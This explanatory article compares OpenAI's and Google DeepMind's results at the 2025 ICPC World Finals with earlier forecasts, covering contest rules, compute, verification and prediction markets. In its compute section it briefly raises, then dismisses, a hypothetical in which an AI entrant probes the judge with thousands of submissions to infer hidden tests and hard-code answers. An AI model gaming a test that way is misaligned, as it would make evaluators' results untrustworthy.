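# OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the 2025 ICPC World Finals: Results Compared with Earlier Forecasts

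## The contest, its scoring and earlier AI results

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which dates from 1970, teams of university students write programs to solve algorithmic problems within a time limit. Local and regional rounds lead to a yearly championship, the ICPC World Finals. At the 2025 finals, held in Baku, Azerbaijan, 139 teams competed on 4 September, and AI systems from two companies attempted the same 12 problems. The system from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, solved all 12, according to the company's account in Willison (2025). Lin and Cheng (2025) reported in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that the system from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, solved 10. The best student team solved 11.

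These scores are hard to compare with expectations because almost nobody had published a forecast about a team contest. Most predictions, and most of the earlier evidence about AI, concerned contests for individuals. Those contests have different rules, and some of the differences favor AI.

### Three students, one computer, five hours

Under the ICPC World Finals rules, a university may send one team of three. The team gets one computer, five hours and a set of problems in English. Its members may not bring phones, calculators or their own code in electronic form. They may program in C, C++, Java, Kotlin or Python.

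An automatic judge runs each submitted program on test inputs that the team cannot see, and accepts it only if it gives the right output on every test within the time limit. Otherwise the team learns the type of failure (a wrong answer, a crash, a timeout or a compilation error) and may try again. There is no partial credit, so a program that fails one test out of a hundred earns nothing. Acceptance does not quite prove that a program is correct. Ernst, Moelands and Pieterse, three former finalists, point out in their guide *Teamwork in Programming Contests* that a program has to produce the right output only for the jury's inputs.

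Teams are ranked by the number of problems they solve, with penalty time breaking ties. For each solved problem, a team's penalty time includes the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for every earlier rejected submission to that problem. Programs that fail to compile add no penalty, and neither do rejected submissions to a problem that the team never solves. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign therefore received no penalty for the 16 failing programs it submitted for Problem G in Baku. The top four teams win gold medals, the next four silver and the next four bronze.

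### The scoreboard in Baku

St. Petersburg State University won with 11 problems and a penalty time of 1,478 minutes. The final scoreboard from ICPC (2025) gives the parts of that total:

| Problem | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute of acceptance | 255 | 53 | – | 37 | 150 | 20 | 298 | 195 | 42 | 81 | 128 | 19 |
| Earlier rejections | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

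The acceptance times sum to 1,278 minutes, and the 10 rejections add 200, giving St. Petersburg the highest penalty time of any team. It still won because no other team solved 11 problems. The University of Tokyo came second with 10 problems and 1,116 minutes, with only one rejected submission. St. Petersburg solved Problem G on its third attempt, two minutes before the end. Without that solution, it would have had 10 problems and 1,140 minutes, and Tokyo would have won.

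Beijing Jiaotong University also solved 10, with a penalty time of 1,425 minutes. The last gold medal went to Tsinghua University, which solved nine problems with a penalty time of 865 minutes, 22 minutes ahead of Peking University. AI companies use "gold-medal level" to mean a score that would have placed among the top four teams in Baku, which required either at least ten solved problems or nine with a penalty time below Tsinghua's. The AI systems were not ranked and received no medals. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) sets the gold threshold at nine problems regardless of time, which is generous because 13 of the 14 teams that solved nine did not win gold.

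The problems varied widely in difficulty. All but one of the 139 teams solved Problem L, the fastest in six minutes, while only two solved Problem G and none solved Problem C. Problem C concerned a network of ducts feeding a set of reservoirs. Each duct could be open, closed or partly open, and the task was to find the settings that filled all the reservoirs soonest. Four teams submitted one program each for it, and the judge rejected all four.

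For an AI system that produces many candidate programs, this scoring is more lenient than the 20-minute penalty suggests. Solving a problem on the tenth attempt adds 180 minutes to the penalty time, but the problem counts as much as one solved on the first attempt. An entrant that solved all 12 problems would have finished ahead of every team in Baku regardless of its penalty time.

### What the shared computer does to a team

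A team of three has 15 hours of combined thinking time but only five hours on its one computer, which Ernst and colleagues call a frequent bottleneck. They advise contestants to write each program out in full on paper, so that typing it takes no more than 15 minutes. After three and a half hours, they recommend debugging before starting any new problem.

An AI system can work on all the problems at once from the first minute, with one or more processes for each. Lin and Cheng write that in the Google DeepMind system, multiple agents propose solutions to a problem, run code and tests in their own terminals, and then improve on one another's attempts. Even with one process per problem, twelve problems over five hours come to 60 hours of work.

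The penalty rule magnifies the effect because the time for every problem is counted from the start of the contest. Suppose ten problems each need 20 minutes at the keyboard. A team that solves them in turn gets them accepted at minutes 20, 40, 60 and so on up to 200, for a total penalty of 1,100 minutes. Ten processes working in parallel finish them all at minute 20, for a total of 200. Differences in penalty time between a student team and an AI system therefore reflect equipment as well as skill. The number of problems solved is a better measure of skill, though extra working time helps there too.

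### Other contests, other scores

Most of the earlier evidence came from three other kinds of contest. In the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school pupils compete individually. Each problem is divided into subtasks with their own points, so a slow or incomplete program can still score. The website Codeforces holds frequent online rounds. AtCoder, a Japanese platform, runs the World Tour Finals, which include a heuristic division where contestants try to keep improving their answers to a problem that has no perfect one.

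| Contest | Entrants | Time and problems | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC World Finals | Teams of three with one computer | 5 hours, 12 problems in 2025 | All or nothing; 20 minutes per rejection on solved problems |
| IOI | Individual school pupils | Two days, 3 problems a day | Up to 100 points per problem; no penalty, at most 50 submissions per problem |
| Codeforces round | Individuals online | About 2 hours, about 5 problems | All or nothing; small penalties |
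| AtCoder heuristic final | Individuals on site | 10 hours, one optimization problem | By quality of the answer |

Codeforces also gives its users a chess-style rating, which rises or falls after each round depending on how they did against other entrants. A user becomes a grandmaster at 2,400 and a legendary grandmaster at 3,000; the best humans are near 4,000. AI companies often quote such ratings for their models, usually from simulations of past rounds. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *FAIR*, warn that these figures have no common protocol behind them. Results vary with the prompt and the choice of problems, and the model's training data may include the problems. Even a sound rating describes performance against individuals in two-hour rounds and cannot be converted directly into a number of problems solved at a World Finals.

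### AI in programming contests before Baku

The earlier AI results begin in February 2022 with AlphaCode. DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system that wrote a huge number of programs for each problem, filtered and grouped them, and submitted at most 10. DeepMind simulated entering AlphaCode in 10 recent Codeforces contests and estimated that it ranked within the top 54% of participants, about the level of the median entrant. The same results gave it a rating of 1,238, which, according to *Programming Is Hard* (2022), put it in the top 28% of users who had competed in the previous six months. The two percentiles compare the same performance with different groups, a distinction often blurred in claims about AI "beating" some share of programmers.

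AlphaCode relied heavily on test-time compute, the computation a system uses to solve a problem after training. A system can use it for many parallel attempts, longer reasoning within one attempt, or repeated rounds of testing and repair. In a timed contest, the score therefore depends partly on hardware. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) gives upper and lower bounds for AlphaCode's rank because the rank depended on how many chips were drawing samples in the time allowed.

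Google DeepMind developed the approach further in AlphaCode 2, which solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 contests within 10 submissions per problem, compared with 25% for its predecessor. The company estimated that it ranked at the 85th percentile of competitors. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), the system generated up to a million programs per problem and ran each on the example in the problem statement, which eliminated about 95% of them. It ran the remaining programs on new inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs. A second model then chose the most promising program from each of the 10 largest groups. The share of problems solved rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each further gain required multiplying the computation. Google DeepMind called the system too costly to operate at scale.

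OpenAI put more of the computation into each attempt. It trained its o1 model to reason at length before replying, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a simulated Codeforces rating of 1,673 for o1, compared with 808 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training. o1-ioi, a version trained further on programming, reached 1,807. Without changing the model, OpenAI raised that rating to 2,092 by discarding programs that failed the public examples, and to 2,214 by using a full procedure for choosing among candidates.

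That system also attempted the 2024 IOI problems under the limits for human contestants, ten hours overall and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points out of 600, which put it at the 49th percentile. Picking the 50 submissions at random would have averaged 156 points. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362, just above the gold threshold of about 360. Its candidates included gold-level programs, but it could not pick them out. A common benchmark measure, pass@k, does not account for this problem. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k independent attempts is correct, so it gives full credit for a correct answer that the system might never have picked out.

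In December 2024 OpenAI announced a Codeforces rating of 2,727 for o3, the successor to o1. Codeforces users were impressed but wary. raoxj (2024), in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, complained that OpenAI had published very little about how it calculated such figures, and another user, di_z, asked OpenAI to enter its models in live rounds. The following February, OpenAI gave more detail and a figure of 2,724, or the 99.8th percentile. This rating still came from simulated contests, though they dated from December 2023 and 2024, after the training data cutoff, and OpenAI used the full sets of tests. A later version of o3 scored 396 on the 2024 IOI problems within the 50-submission limit. OpenAI sampled about 1,000 solutions per problem and used a crude rule to select the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. The model had also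 begun checking its solutions by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of the fast one.

In May 2025 an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI came 21st among more than 1,000 people in a live AtCoder heuristic contest, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. In July an OpenAI model came second in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, behind Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho. Slashdot's *Exhausted Man Defeats AI Model In World Coding Championship* quotes an Ars Technica report that he finished the ten-hour contest "completely exhausted". A year later an OpenAI system beat every human in the algorithm division, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reported.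 The second-place finish in 2025 was strong evidence that a model could work for hours and gradually improve a solution, but weaker evidence about ICPC problems, where a nearly optimal answer earns no credit.

The closest precedent came in August 2025, a month before Baku. OpenAI entered the online track of that year's IOI under the same time and submission limits as the students, and its score would have placed sixth among 330 human participants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reports that, unlike the year before, the company used a group of general-purpose models and trained none of them specially for the event. In one year OpenAI had risen from the middle of the field to near the top, on new problems. However, an IOI score can include points for partly solved problems, while the ICPC counts only complete solutions, so sixth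 place did not by itself show how many problems the system could fully solve.

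## What the two AI systems solved in Baku, and under what conditions

OpenAI's system solved every problem in Baku. Google DeepMind's system missed two but solved Problem C, which no student team solved. The companies used different methods under different conditions, and neither disclosed how much computation it used.

### OpenAI's entry

OpenAI entered two models: GPT-5, which was already available to the public, and an unreleased experimental reasoning model. Willison quotes Mostafa Rohaninejad, who worked on the project, describing the procedure. The system received the problems in the same PDF form as the students. Both models wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. The judge accepted the first submission on 11 problems, all of which GPT-5 had answered correctly. GPT-5 failed on the hardest problem, which the experimental model solved on the ninth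 submission.

Both models attempted the problems multiple times, the research lead, Ahmed El-Kishky, said in an interview, as reported by Crouse (2025), in *How OpenAI Trained to Beat the World's Best Coders*. Some news reports gave the impression that GPT-5 got 11 problems right on the first try. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest*, for example, credits it with 11 correct answers "on the first attempt". GPT-5 may have written many wrong programs that were never submitted to the judge, but the number is unknown, as Romero (2025), in *A Tandem of GPT-5 And [Mystery Model] Has Beaten the Best Human* points out. In benchmark terms, GPT-5's 11 problems are a pass@k result with an undisclosed k, and a different model had to find the right answer among the k.

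Choosing which solutions to submit was itself an achievement. A year earlier, o1-ioi had needed 10,000 submissions per problem to reach the IOI gold threshold. In Baku, the experimental model chose a correct solution for 11 of the 12 problems before getting any verdict from the judge. El-Kishky confirmed that the models could compile and test their programs in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code), which helped, though they had no internet access.

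Rohaninejad also said that OpenAI had trained no model specifically for the ICPC and had used "no bespoke test-time harness", meaning no software built to steer the models through this contest. OpenAI did have one model select from the work of two, but that is a general method, not one specific to the contest. El-Kishky said the team did a dry run a week before the finals and spent long nights making sure everything worked.

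### The problem that took nine submissions

Rohaninejad did not name the hardest problem. It was probably not Problem C, although some press reports have assumed so because no student team solved that one. In a Codeforces discussion started by jonathanirvings, one participant wondered whether the public version of GPT-5 could really solve Problem C "as OpenAI claims". If GPT-5 solved it, Problem C was among the 11 that needed only one submission.

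The most likely candidate is Problem G, "Lava Moat" (ICPC, 2025). Student teams submitted 31 programs for it, and the judge accepted two, the first at minute 270. This assumes that, apart from Problem C, the hardest problem for students was also the hardest for the models, but El-Kishky said that some problems were difficult for humans and not for an AI, and vice versa.

Crouse's account of the last problem also differs slightly from Rohaninejad's, in that the experimental model solved it on its second attempt, not its ninth. The accounts can both be true if GPT-5 wrote the first seven programs submitted. In that case, the experimental model approved seven wrong programs from GPT-5 and one of its own before it found a correct one, so its judgment was much less reliable on the hardest problem.

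### Google DeepMind's entry

Google DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. It competed remotely under the organizers' guidance and started 10 minutes after the students. Several agents wrote, ran and revised programs, and the company had trained the model by reinforcement learning on some of the hardest programming problems available. Lin and Cheng thank six competitive programming experts for their insights. They call the system "Gemini Deep Think for ICPC", which suggests more specialization than OpenAI described, but they do not say that any of its training was for this contest alone.

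Gemini solved eight problems within 45 minutes. At the same point in their contest, the 139 student teams had together solved only five different problems, and no team had solved more than four. Within three hours, Gemini had solved ten. Tsinghua led the student teams at that point with nine, and St. Petersburg had eight. Gemini solved no more in the remaining time, while St. Petersburg solved another three.

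The two problems Gemini missed appear to be B ("Blackboard Game") and G. Only eight student teams solved B, the fewest for any problem except C and G. St. Petersburg, the winning team, solved both B and G, so together it and Gemini would have solved every problem.

Lin and Cheng give Gemini's "combined total time" as 677 minutes without saying whether this includes the 20-minute penalties for rejected submissions. A participant in the Codeforces discussion reported that Gemini made 17 submissions for its 10 problems, so the penalties came to at most 140 minutes. If the 677 minutes exclude penalties, the eight early solutions must total at least 317 minutes, or about 40 each, because the two later ones came within three hours and so account for at most 360. This is barely possible, since all eight early solutions came within 45 minutes and Problem C within 30. If the figure includes 140 minutes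 of penalties, the solution times total 537 minutes, which is easily consistent with these limits.

The figure therefore probably includes penalties. The late start leaves some doubt, because counting from the students' start instead of Gemini's would add 10 minutes to every problem. Either way, Gemini would have placed second, behind only St. Petersburg, which solved 11 problems. Even with 140 minutes added for rejections and 100 for the late start, Gemini's total would be 917 minutes, 199 fewer than that of Tokyo, the best student team with 10 problems.

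### How Gemini solved Problem C

In Problem C, "Bride of Pipe Stream", liquid flows down through a network of stations and ducts into reservoirs. *ICPC 2025*, an online archive of solutions, explains that the liquid arriving at a station can be split among its outgoing ducts in any proportion. Each duct passes on what it receives to lower stations and reservoirs in fixed percentages. The job is finished when the last reservoir is full, so if the reservoirs are the same size, the aim is to make the smallest inflow as large as possible. There are infinitely many ways to split the liquid, so a program cannot try them all.

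For example, a station might have a red duct and a blue duct, which feed two reservoirs, X and Y. The red duct sends 80% of its liquid to X and 20% to Y. The blue duct sends 30% to X and 70% to Y.

Gemini began by giving each reservoir a priority value. Suppose a liter reaching X is worth 70 points and a liter reaching Y is worth 30. A liter sent down the red duct is then worth 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 points, and a liter sent down the blue duct is worth 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 30 = 42, so the best choice under these priorities is to send everything down the red duct. In a larger network, a program can start at the reservoirs and work upward. At each station, it calculates the value of each duct from the values already found below, then stores the highest for the stations above to use. This technique is called dynamic programming, and it builds an answer from stored answers to smaller problems.

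Sending everything down the red duct is a poor answer to the original problem because Y gets only 20% of the liquid, but the calculation also gives an upper limit. The priorities total 100, so if both reservoirs received more than 62% of the flow, each liter would be worth more than 62 points on average, and the program has found that 62 is the maximum. Other priorities give other limits. With 50 points for each reservoir, a liter is worth 50 whichever reservoir it reaches, so no setting can give both more than 50%.

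The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, guarantees that some setting achieves the lowest of these limits. In the example, sending 40% of the liquid down the red duct and 60% down the blue one gives each reservoir exactly half. Gemini could therefore search for the priorities that make the limit as low as possible instead of searching through the duct settings.

That search is much easier because the limit, plotted against the priorities, forms a bowl with no low points that could be mistaken for the lowest. To find the lowest point along one line, a program can use ternary search, which compares the heights one third and two thirds of the way along, discards the outer third next to the higher point, and repeats. Fifty rounds shrink the range by a factor of more than 600 million. With three reservoirs, the program has to choose only two priorities, since the third is whatever is left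 of the 100 points. For every value it tries for one priority, it runs a full search over the other. Fifty rounds of each search, with two points per round, require 10,000 passes through the network, which a computer can do quickly if the network is not too large.

Each of these techniques is well known. The difficult step is seeing that the minimax theorem turns an unmanageable search into a simple one, and Gemini took that step within half an hour. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system also solved the problem. Only four teams submitted a program for it, so the students' failure is weaker evidence of its difficulty than it looks. Each team has only one computer, which gives it good reason to work on problems that others are already solving.

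### Two sets of conditions

Google DeepMind's system competed remotely under conditions close to those of the students' contest. OpenAI's competed in what the ICPC called a "special AI test environment", connected to the local judge. The ICPC also said in its announcement that the OpenAI team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment", according to a passage quoted in the discussion that jonathanirvings started. This reportedly meant that wrong answers carried no penalty. One participant suspected that OpenAI had sought looser conditions in order to outshine Google.

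Looser conditions of this kind could not have changed OpenAI's place, because penalty time only breaks ties. If the judge had accepted all 12 of OpenAI's programs in the last minute, its penalty time would have been 12 × 300 minutes plus 160 for the eight rejections, or 3,760 minutes. That is more than twice St. Petersburg's total, but OpenAI would still have finished first. Without official penalty times, however, the two AI systems cannot be compared on speed.

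The talk of a special environment seems to contradict OpenAI's claim, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, that its system competed under the same conditions as the students. Romero quotes a more detailed version, which lists identical hidden tests, time and memory limits, hardware specifications and sandboxes for evaluation. These terms make sense for the machine that runs the submitted programs. For example, the ICPC problem set limits every program to 2 gigabytes of memory and the judging software enforces that limit, so a program written by GPT-5 had to meet the same standard as one written by a student. But the models that wrote the programs did not run on a contestant's computer, and the list does not limit how many machines they could use.

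### Compute, cost and outside checks

One Codeforces user raised the possibility that an AI system could exploit the judge. Since the ICPC sets no limit on submissions, an entrant could in theory send thousands of programs, learn something about the hidden tests from each verdict, and write special code for the tests it kept failing. Another user replied that the judge does not reveal which test a program failed, and saw no sign of such cheating. The submission counts are a better answer still:

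| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | St. Petersburg | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 12 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Submissions | 20 | 17 | 21 | 11 |

Twenty submissions are too few for anyone to extract the hidden tests for a whole contest. Both systems made about as few submissions as the winning students, though Tokyo's submissions were more accurate than either system's.

The objection about computation is harder to answer because neither company disclosed how many machines it used, how many candidate programs it generated or what the run cost. Both systems kept to the contest's five-hour limit, so they could solve these problems in the time allowed. Without the missing figures, however, the results don't establish that the systems were better than three students with comparable resources, or that anyone could have afforded to use them for ordinary work.

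Neither the finalists nor the models had seen the contest problems before, and finalists also spend years learning from old problems. This weakens the complaint that a model has learned a vast number of algorithms while students bring only a few pages of printed notes.

Outsiders could not repeat either run exactly. El-Kishky said that OpenAI would not release the experimental model, although the research behind it might reach later products. Google's subscribers could use only what Lin and Cheng call a "lightweight version" of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. One Codeforces user complained that the public GPT-5 Pro had worked for more than 40 minutes on the first problem of a recent top-division round, normally the easiest of the set, without solving it. The complaint shows why programmers hesitated to take the result as a measure of the product they could buy, but it is weak evidence about the system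 in Baku, which had help from another model and used an unknown amount of computation.

The ICPC confirmed that Google DeepMind's solutions were complete and accepted, but the company said this review did not cover "our system, processes, or underlying model". The ICPC described OpenAI's result as achieved under its "oversight", and at least one Codeforces user asked what that had involved. The programs are the best-supported part of both results because they passed the official tests and both companies published them. At that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, by contrast, OpenAI had relied on three former medalists to grade its answers, as Ticong notes.

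The only evidence for everything else, including the lack of internet access and human help, is the companies' word. One skeptic in the Codeforces discussion doubted that the experimental model existed, and found it absurd that OpenAI's system had apparently solved Problem C before the very easy Problem L. Another user gave the obvious explanation that separate copies of the system worked on all the problems at once. Secret human help is unlikely. Both companies could call on expert programmers, and The Decoder mentions a former ICPC world champion who works on OpenAI's reasoning models. But the helpers would have had to outperform every team in Baku, and OpenAI's later victory over the human finalists at AtCoder makes it easier to believe that its models did the work.

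## What forecasters expected, and how the forecasts turned out

Before the finals in Baku, forecasters seem to have published only one prediction that mentioned the ICPC. It was a question on Manifold, a prediction market where users bet play money, about whether an AI would outcompete the best humans at any one of the IOI, the ICPC or Codeforces before 2025. On 20 September 2024, traders' bets implied a 14% chance, according to the list of related questions beside another Manifold question, *Will AI outcompete best humans in competitive programming*. That broader question did not specify a contest and stood at 7%.

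The 14% question would probably have resolved Yes if its deadline had been a year later, because the best humans at the ICPC are student teams and OpenAI's system beat them all. But no version with a later deadline appears to exist, so comparing the forecast with the results in Baku requires extrapolating from the 2024 price.

Suppose the chance of an AI beating the best humans at one of the three contests is the same every day. A 14% chance over the 102 days left in 2024 means an 86% chance that it doesn't happen in that time. The finals in Baku, on 4 September 2025, came 349 days after the price, which is 3.42 periods of 102 days. The chance that it doesn't happen by then is 0.86 to the power of 3.42, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that it does.

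The 40% is only illustrative because the big contests fall on a few dates. The 2024 IOI and ICPC World Finals were both over by 20 September, so for the rest of that year Codeforces was almost the only place an AI could meet the condition. The next 349 days included both championships, and AI models were improving throughout. A trader who thought 14% was right should therefore have put the chance above 40% for the longer period. But 14% may have been too high to begin with, because traders had little incentive to correct it. Betting against it meant tying up 86 units of play money to win 14.

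### Forecasts about individual contests

The other forecasts concerned contests for individuals. Several come from Metaculus, a site where users submit probabilities instead of placing bets. There, 489 forecasters answered *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024). Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) asked for a date, while Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI* asked whether the same milestone would be reached by the end of 2025.

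Two more Manifold markets concerned Codeforces ratings. *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* used a threshold of 3,985, the highest human rating at the end of 2024. In *Top score on codeforces by an AI model*, traders chose among ranges for the best AI rating at the end of 2025.

| Question | Date of forecast | Forecast | Forecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins a Codeforces contest in 2024 (RyanBeck) | Final | 0.8% | 489 | No |
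| Date of an AI gold at the IOI (Metaculus) | Final | Median 28 November 2025 | 42 | 3 February 2025 |
| AI gold at the IOI before 2026 (Manifold) | 31 January 2025 | 84% | 10 | Yes |
| The same (Manifold) | 23 February 2025 | 87% | 17 | Yes |
| AI rating above 3,985 by the end of 2025 (Manifold) | 9 January 2025 | 69% | 3 | Probably No |
| The same (Manifold) | 31 January 2025 | 42% | 6 | Probably No |
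| The same (Manifold) | 12 July 2025 | 25% | 25 | Probably No |
| Top AI rating of 4,000 or more at the end of 2025 (Manifold) | 4 April 2025 | 66% | 28 | Probably No |
| The same (Manifold) | 12 April 2025 | 72% | 28 | Probably No |

The forecasters who gave an AI a 1% chance of winning a Codeforces contest in 2024 were right, but the outcome depended on whether AI companies would enter their models in live rounds, as well as on the models' ability. The companies instead calculated ratings from simulations of past rounds. Ability alone would still have justified a low forecast, because even o3's rating was more than 1,200 points below the best human's.

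### The IOI gold came early

AI reached the IOI gold milestone earlier than forecasters expected. Metaculus dated it to 3 February 2025, almost ten months before the median forecast. The range covering the middle half of the forecasts started at 1 March 2025, so forecasters had given less than a 25% chance to a gold that early.

This outcome was based on a score that OpenAI obtained by running o3 on the 2024 problems after the contest had ended. Manifold's rules allowed this, provided that the problems came from the most recent IOI, the model had not seen them, and the time and submission limits matched those for humans. The rules set no limit on computation. Requiring a live contest would have delayed the outcome only until August 2025, when OpenAI's system reached gold level at that year's IOI, still about three months before the median forecast.

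Manifold's traders did better than Metaculus' forecasters on the same milestone. Metaculus' median of 28 November 2025 implied a chance only slightly above 50% of the event happening before 2026, while Manifold's price in late January was 84%. But the traders were slow to notice the result. On 23 February, almost three weeks after the date that settled the question, the price was still only 87%. In March a user pointed to OpenAI's paper and complained that nobody on the site had noticed it. The market resolved on 18 April.

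A similar lag may explain the forecasts for Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021), which is about coding problems that an AI solves on its first try. In March 2025 the median answer of 139 forecasters was 2027. After Baku it was 26 May 2027, with only two more forecasters. The Baku results should have moved the estimate, even though they left the question unsettled because OpenAI's models could write many programs before choosing the first one to submit. The small number of new forecasters suggests that many of the old forecasts were not updated.

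### The best human rating was further away than it looked

On Codeforces ratings, the traders erred in the other direction and were too optimistic. The price for a rating above 3,985 fell from 69% in early January to 42% at the end of that month, rose to 68% in early April and fell to 25% in July. The January prices deserve little weight because they reflect the opinions of only three to six people. But the market on the top rating had 28 traders in April, and they were just as optimistic.

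Evidence from early 2026 suggests that both markets should have resolved No. In a Codeforces post, dhuamanilu (2026) reported a rating of 3,455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model released on 12 February 2026, and called the benchmarks "crazy". That reaction would make little sense if a company had already announced 3,985. Gemini earned this rating without running code, so it might have scored higher with tools, and OpenAI may have had a stronger model that it never rated. But the first market counted only ratings that a company announced and verified.

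If the best AI rating at the end of 2025 was below 3,500, it fell in a range that traders in April had given about a 12% chance. Such forecasts are commonly scored by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, with No counted as zero and Yes as one. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. On the market for a rating above 3,985, a No outcome gives a score of 0.48 for the 69% forecast in early January, 0.46 for the 68% in April and 0.06 for the 25% in July. The July forecast was easier to make because half the year had passed.

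The optimism was understandable, because OpenAI's rating had risen by more than 1,000 points within months between o1 and o3. Another gain of that size would have brought it to 3,781, close to the best human's rating. But even a few hundred points make a large difference at this level. Under the Elo formula behind these ratings, an entrant rated *d* points below another finishes ahead with a probability of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)). An AI rated 3,455 would therefore beat a human rated 3,985 in fewer than one round in 20, if its simulated rating means the same as a human's, which Pan and colleagues give reason to doubt.

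### OpenAI's prediction and the programmers' guesses

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar forecast to students on 3 February 2025, at an event that the University of Tokyo's *Dialogue at UTokyo GlobE #14* (2025) describes. He said that o3 was the world's 175th best competitive programmer, that an internal model had reached about 50th, and that OpenAI might reach first place by the end of the year.

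Ranks understated the rating gap that remained to first place. A rating of 3,000 corresponds roughly to the top 50, according to arvindr9 in *Navigating competitive programming in the era of LLMs*. Moving from 175th place to 50th therefore took about 270 points, but moving from 50th to first took almost 1,000 more.

The results in Baku did not fulfill Altman's prediction, which was about a ranking of individuals. An AI that beats the best student team has not necessarily beaten the best programmer in the world, who may be too old to compete or may not attend a university that qualified. That summer, OpenAI's systems had also lost to five students at the IOI and to Przemysław Dębiak at the AtCoder heuristic final. Four days before that final, traders had given AI a 25% chance of beating the humans there, according to Manifold's list of related questions.

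Romero argues in his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, that AI will overtake people more easily on problems too big for one person, because people coordinate badly. The contrast between the IOI and the ICPC finals in Baku fits this argument, but the students on each team had to share one computer, which is a simpler explanation for much of their disadvantage.

Altman had hedged his prediction with a "maybe", and he had a commercial interest in high expectations. Codeforces users had less to gain, and their guesses varied widely. In a thread about when AI would surpass the best competitive programmers, one user predicted 8 August 2025 and another January 2026. A third expected it around 2045, arguing that each step toward the top is much harder than the last. Others were sure only that it would happen before 2030.

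Eleven days before the World Finals in Baku, arvindr9, a former ICPC finalist from Georgia Tech, recalled in a post having expected, like many others, that mathematics and computing olympiads would be the last thing AI would become good at. The reasoning was that good contest problems are original, whereas AI models depend largely on their training data. By the time of the post, arvindr9 had already concluded, because of o3, that AI was the better programmer of the two.

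The results in Baku led at least one user to make a bolder forecast. In the discussion that jonathanirvings started, this user offered to bet $100 that within a year an AI would beat tourist, one of the world's best competitive programmers, in three out of ten top-division Codeforces rounds. By the Elo formula, a 30% chance of winning each round corresponds to a rating about 150 points below tourist's, so the user was not betting that AI would overtake the best individual.

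### When AI overtook the best individuals

The first live AI wins over entire fields of individual contestants came in optimization contests. After the Baku finals, an agent from Sakana AI placed first in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, ahead of 804 human participants. It used several companies' models and had four hours to improve its answer. Sakana AI called this the first known win by an AI agent in a major real-time optimization contest, but it was one of AtCoder's regular contests, not its invitational final.

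The AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026 were the clearest test, and OpenAI's system won both divisions. The organizers had chosen a heuristic problem that was supposed to favor humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Even so, Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score.

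The algorithm division was more like the ICPC, since a program had to solve a problem exactly. Its 12 human finalists competed individually over seven hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, and ranks entrants first by points, then by time and wrong attempts. OpenAI's system solved all five for 8,300 points, while the runner-up, who competes as tour1st, scored 4,300. The Decoder reports that no human solved problem C or E, so the runner-up's points must have come from A, B and D.

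The system solved problems A, B and C quickly, but D took about three hours and E took longer. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. The system had no internet access and used a small amount of software to scale up its computation. OpenAI sponsored the event, but AtCoder judged the live contest, so the sponsorship is a weak reason to doubt the scores.

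Minaiev also said that OpenAI's system could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. Understanding AI reports that the company's 2025 models were not good enough to compete in the algorithm division. Both statements suggest that AI passed the best individuals at exact problem-solving in the first half of 2026. Altman's end-of-year target was therefore too early, but probably only by months, and the Codeforces user who guessed January 2026 came very close. The AtCoder result suggests that the user who offered the $100 bet would have had a good chance of winning, although AtCoder is a different site with different problems.

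In August, AI outscored the best individuals a second time, at the IOI in Tashkent. The best human score was 498.27 out of 600, by Xu Qiwen of China, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). Ficek and colleagues report that a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA scored 535.4 on the same problems. They ran it during the contest, before the problems became public, with the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the pupils had.

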